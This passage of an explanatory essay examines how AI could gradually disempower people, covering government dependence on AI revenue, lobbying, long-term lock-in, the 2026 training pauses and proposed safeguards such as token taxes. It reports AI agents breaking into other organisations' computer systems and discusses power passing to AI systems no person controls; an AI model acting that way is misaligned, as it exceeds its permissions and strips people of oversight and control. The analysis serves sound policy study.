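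Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI systems to cooperate, because each can weaken people's position just by doing its job well. AI companies that compete for customers can also want the same laws, such as lower taxes on AI. Rivalry could still help people in some cases. One company's AI system might expose another's fraud, or take over its work if a government shut it down.

### Governments that live on AI revenue

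Most governments get much of their revenue from workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. The table uses ε = 0.5 for illustration.

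| Capital share | Maximum labour tax revenue, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

A government that spends 40% of GDP could fund itself from labour taxes alone in the first row, but in the remaining rows it would need other revenue, most obviously from AI companies and their owners.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. A rentier state can use that income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. A government that taxes data centres rather than skilled workers also has more financial reason to pay for power stations than for good schools.

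Carvalho argues that European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. He fears that AI and robots would remove that need and make revolt easier to suppress, so the rich would have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

But oil money does not determine a country's politics. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, and it has saved much of its oil income in a public fund. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens little political power but pay for generous public services. The comparison suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. But AI could weaken citizens more than oil does. Even an oil-rich dictator needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.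 Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work these people do.

Governments can tax and regulate AI companies, but doing so becomes riskier as governments come to depend on the revenue. Suppose a government raises £1,000 billion a year, including £300 billion from AI companies. A company that pays a tenth of the £300 billion can threaten to leave and take 3% of the government's revenue with it. If AI companies instead pay £900 billion of the total, a company that pays a tenth of that can threaten a 9% loss, and the government has much less revenue from workers to fall back on.

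A company might not have to leave a country to avoid its taxes. Carvalho notes that it could register its software in a tax haven and have its local branch pay large fees to use the software, leaving little taxable profit where it does business. He expects governments to strike deals with the AI companies, which would then gain influence over government spending.

Redistribution can make people better off without giving them more power. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they depend on the government for the money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens used to fund the government through their taxes, but now it could cut off their income if they offended it.

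### Losing the power to change course

Markets and governments can also make each other less responsive to people. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying for favourable laws, which can increase the profits available for more lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can also influence the voters who might restrain them. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

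Governments may help AI companies without any lobbying. Carvalho expects governments not to slow AI down because the United States and its allies fear falling behind China, and because rich countries need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. The US Treasury puts the government's unfunded spending obligations over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion. He expects the US government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and perhaps protect the leaders from competition.

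International competition also discourages a country from restricting AI on its own. Suppose one country requires human approval for large business decisions and grows at 3% a year, while a rival has no such rule and grows at 6%. If their economies start out equal, the rival's will be about twice as large after 24 years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries where people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. A treaty could prevent this, but only if each country could check that the others were obeying it.

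*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose control while their institutions look unchanged. In its scenario, officials delegate more to AI as they lose the capacity to deliberate, and lose more of that capacity as they delegate. People still vote and governments still set budgets, but AI makes the decisions that matter. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

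Protest could become harder too. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought AI facial-recognition systems after unrest and then reduced it.

Loyal AI could instead make citizens more powerful. An adviser that worked only for one voter could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain who would gain from it and draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. But a voter who can't check the adviser's reasoning has to trust both it and whoever trained it. And a government that doesn't need her taxes, work or cooperation can ignore her, however well informed she is. Loyal AI would help most if people had it while they still had the power to act on its advice.

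Kulveit and colleagues worry that power could pass to AI systems and to institutions that no person controls. Carvalho's main concern is that AI could be loyal to the wrong people, and that a small human elite might use it to do without everyone else. In one of his examples, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer has to hire anyone or sell anything, so the government has no transactions to tax.

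The two dangers need different remedies. Better methods for making AI obey its owner would help stop AI systems from gaining power, but in Carvalho's scenario they would strengthen the elite. He thinks citizens may have to rely on divisions within the elite, since one faction might support citizens against another.

### What very long-lasting lock-in would require

A country could be unable to reverse its dependence on AI for decades and still change a great deal over a few centuries. In *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022, according to Forethought), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make much longer lock-in technically possible, with an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this is likely.

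Institutions now change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, perhaps as an AI system that understood them in detail. It could keep several copies, compare them regularly and repair any that differed from the rest.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage each year. A single copy then has a 63% chance of damage within a century. If the institution keeps five copies and repairs them every year, it loses the original only if at least three are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 a year if damage to each copy is independent. It would not be independent in a war that destroyed all five at once, and the system would then fail.

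Besides preserving its goal, the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued it and a way to catch any that began to behave differently, such as comparing their decisions with those of a stored original. It would also have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

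Economic dominance is therefore not enough to keep an AI-run economy from changing. A thousand AI companies could produce 99% of the world's output while pursuing different goals and driving one another out of business. People might have no way to regain control of that economy, but nothing would keep it the same from one century to the next. Conversely, a small country with only a tiny share of world output could use AGI to preserve its constitution, but only for as long as stronger countries left it alone.

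### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies stopped parts of their work after their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

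A pause in training leaves equipment idle and delays new products. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing for training, a two-week pause would waste up to about $770 million, or less if it used the chips to serve customers. The delay may cost more than the idle chips if customers move to a competitor. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing in the autumn, but the pauses may have contributed little to this, because Anthropic was competing for many of the same customers.

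Similar pauses might be possible even in an economy that depended heavily on AI. In the food example, the existing system could keep planning deliveries while its developer stopped training the next one. Withdrawing the existing system would be much harder. OpenAI kept earning money from its existing models during its pause, so the pauses are good evidence that companies can delay new AI systems but weak evidence that a country could stop using existing ones. The companies also chose to pause, and a government that ordered a pause might meet much more resistance.

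Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, a constraint from outside the AI industry. Such a pause delays new data centres without shutting down existing ones, so much of the cost falls on companies waiting to build. If a planned data centre would earn $300 million a year after running costs, a six-month delay would cost its owner about $150 million. A state that relied on AI could still tolerate a pause if its existing data centres met its needs. That would be harder if the state needed new ones to meet rising demand, or if taxes on data centres paid for its schools. Companies could also respond to a pause in one state by building in another.

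### Safeguards and what each would protect

Keeping people able to do essential work would reduce the cost of switching AI off. In the food example, suppose the country keeps 5,000 human planners who regularly practise the work. A sudden switch-off would then cause a loss of £15 billion instead of £25 billion. At £40,000 each, the planners cost £200 million a year, so they are worth keeping if the chance of a sudden switch-off is more than 2% a year.

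The planners would need to keep doing real planning to stay competent. The government could have them run one region without AI, which would also show whether they were still able to. Companies would be reluctant to pay for this kind of practice because most of the benefit would go to the public. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of the money to support human participation in important industries.

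Carvalho recommends that democracies other than the United States develop their own AI systems. This would protect them from a foreign company that threatened to cut off their supply, and their governments could tax domestic companies more easily, but it would not reduce their dependence on AI.

#### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that AI models process for customers. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect $10 on a customer's $100 bill for tokens. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries without large AI companies would receive revenue too. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers because they want to tax only final consumption.

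AI developers could avoid some of the tax by under-reporting tokens, so the cloud companies that run their models would check the numbers in up to three stages:

- They would first try to verify the token count from outside, without access to the model's internal workings.
- If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use.
- If that failed too, they would inspect the model from the inside.

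Some cloud companies also develop AI models, and Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to them, so Google, for example, would check its own tax bill. It would also be difficult to tax people who run a free model on their own computers, because they don't buy tokens from anyone. Irwin and colleagues list this among the problems that need more research. They also consider the objections that the tax could discourage innovation, that countries with powerful AI industries could block it, and that a tax on the number of calculations might work better.

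Falling prices could shrink tax revenue. If the price of a piece of work falls to a fifth in a year, the tax on it falls from $10 to $2, and total revenue falls unless people use at least five times as much AI. The exemption for businesses also leaves out a large part of the market. If households spend £100 billion on AI services and companies spend £900 billion, a 10% tax raises £10 billion instead of £100 billion.

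A token tax would help a government pay for public services as labour taxes shrank, but it would also make the government more reliant on AI revenue. Exempting businesses would keep the government financially interested in household incomes, because it would raise more when households had more to spend. Irwin and colleagues want the tax adopted before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

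#### Ownership and political control

Broad ownership of capital would make people less dependent on wages and government payments. Suppose every adult owned shares that paid £15,000 a year. A government that wanted to punish its critics by cutting off this income would have to confiscate their property, which is usually legally harder than cancelling a benefit. The protection would weaken if people sold their shares or if wealth became concentrated again.

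Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. In an example from Carvalho, an investor owns 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company owns 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those owns 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. Millions of small shareholders could receive most of the profits and still have no say. Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy one person or company controls, as well as their share of each market.

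He also proposes choosing some legislators at random from the population. They might represent ordinary people better than politicians who need donations from AI companies. They would have less experience, which Carvalho considers a smaller problem if AI can supply expertise. But legislators who relied on AI for expertise might not notice when its advice favoured the companies that supplied it.

Governments could also require human oversight of important decisions or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, so that people could see their influence shrinking before they lost it. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because costlier rules create stronger incentives to evade them.

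Suppose a company would save £1 million a year by ignoring a rule on human oversight, and inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it each year. The fine would have to exceed £10 million to make obeying the rule worthwhile. If AI improved until the company would save £3 million a year, the fine would have to exceed £30 million, or inspectors would have to catch more offenders. To keep the rule working, a government would have to enforce it more strictly as AI improved, even though it might also be growing more dependent on AI companies.
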